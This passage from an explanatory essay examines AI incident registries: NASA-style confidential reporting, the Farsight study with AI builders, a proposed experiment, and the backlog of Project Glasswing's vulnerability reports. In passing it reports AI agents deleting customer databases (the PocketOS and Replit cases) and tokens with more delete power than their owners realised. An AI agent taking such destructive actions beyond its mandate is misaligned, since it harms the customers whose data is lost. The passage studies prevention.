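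Confidential reporting gives airlines and regulators more information and has helped them find particular hazards, such as confusing charts and procedures. Its effect on accidents is much harder to isolate, because aircraft, radar and training improved over the same decades. Counting reports doesn't settle the matter, since people may file more of them because there is more danger or because they trust the system more. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

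AI registries contain few near misses of this kind. Kumar and colleagues observe that people seldom report cases in which a safeguard worked. If Railway's 48-hour delay saved a customer's database, the customer would have little reason to report it, and the engineer who left the token in an unrelated file would have good reason to keep quiet. A protected reporting channel could encourage that engineer to speak up, but it would also have to protect the company, which might otherwise fear that a customer would use the report in a lawsuit.

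Removing names from a report protects the reporter but also removes details that could help others. A report that omits the company, the model version and the cloud host may be safe to publish but too vague for an engineer to use. NASA addresses this by letting analysts contact the reporter for more information before they remove the identifying details. An AI registry could do the same, but it would need staff who understand agents well enough to ask the right questions.

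### Tests with people who build AI

The closest thing to a direct test with AI builders is a 2024 study of a tool called Farsight. Zijie Wang, Chinmay Kulkarni and colleagues designed it for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. Farsight reads the builder's prompt and displays news articles about similar past incidents. Someone building a tool to screen job applicants, for example, might see reports of biased hiring software. Farsight also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it could affect and what harm could follow.

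Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people who build AI prototypes. After using it, participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own, and they found it more useful than existing resources. This supports the idea that past cases teach people what to look for. But Farsight combined incident reports with suggestions from a model, so the improvement can't be credited to the registry alone. The study also measured the harms people could think of and did not track whether their applications caused fewer failures.

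Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the registry prevents repeated failures, although their paper's full title includes the words "Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures". They offer the registry for finding relevant cases and checking what safety tests cover, and say that it can't show whether a safeguard works.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether registry entries help engineers find faults before launch. They could give 100 engineers the same agent set-up to review, with several planted faults taken from real incidents, such as a token that can delete more than its owner realises. Half would receive the relevant registry entries, and the other half would spend the same time reading general safety advice. The experiment should also include faults that appear in no entry, because a list of past failures might draw attention away from new ones, as AI-written critiques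 may have distracted code reviewers from serious problems.

The result would also depend on whether people get the right entries. Engineers in such an experiment would be given them, but a real team has to search for them, and the AI Incident Database's own matching failed to connect the PocketOS and Replit deletions. Farsight shows people incidents while they work, which seems more promising than expecting busy developers to consult a database.

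### From reports to repairs

A registry can collect problems faster than people can fix them. The clearest example is a record of software flaws, which researchers report before anyone exploits them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find flaws in important software. The project reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, and tracks the flaws in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the researcher Patrick Garrity, examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown.

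| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

The ledger understates the number of repairs. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date (2026) lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. About 12% of the reported flaws therefore have a fix, compared with 4% going by the ledger's labels. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement for its own products.

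Even by Anthropic's figures, 4,458 reported flaws were still waiting for a patch. If the 629 patches arrived evenly over the project's seven months, maintainers were fixing about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about four years, even with no new reports. The true wait may be shorter, since many reports were recent and Anthropic points out that patches take a long time to create. But the total number of suspected flaws grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, far faster than maintainers could fix them.

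People also have to check the findings before anyone can repair them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and that its own human capacity was the bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic sent maintainers a further 3,225 findings without this independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but this shifts the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms to maintainers, who have little time to spare.

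Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, illustrates the burden. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided. The share of valid reports was much lower than the 94.2% among findings that security firms had reviewed, though curl is a single, heavily examined project. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

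Checking each report before sending it seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small project to find flaws. It verifies every finding before contacting the maintainers and includes reproducible evidence, and it says they have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison with Anthropic is not entirely fair, because KIberblick chose only 15 projects, while Anthropic reported flaws in 680. Checking every finding also took KIberblick time, which kept the number of reports low. An incident registry that accepted automatic reports from millions of agents would likewise have to pay people to check the entries or leave the checking to its readers.
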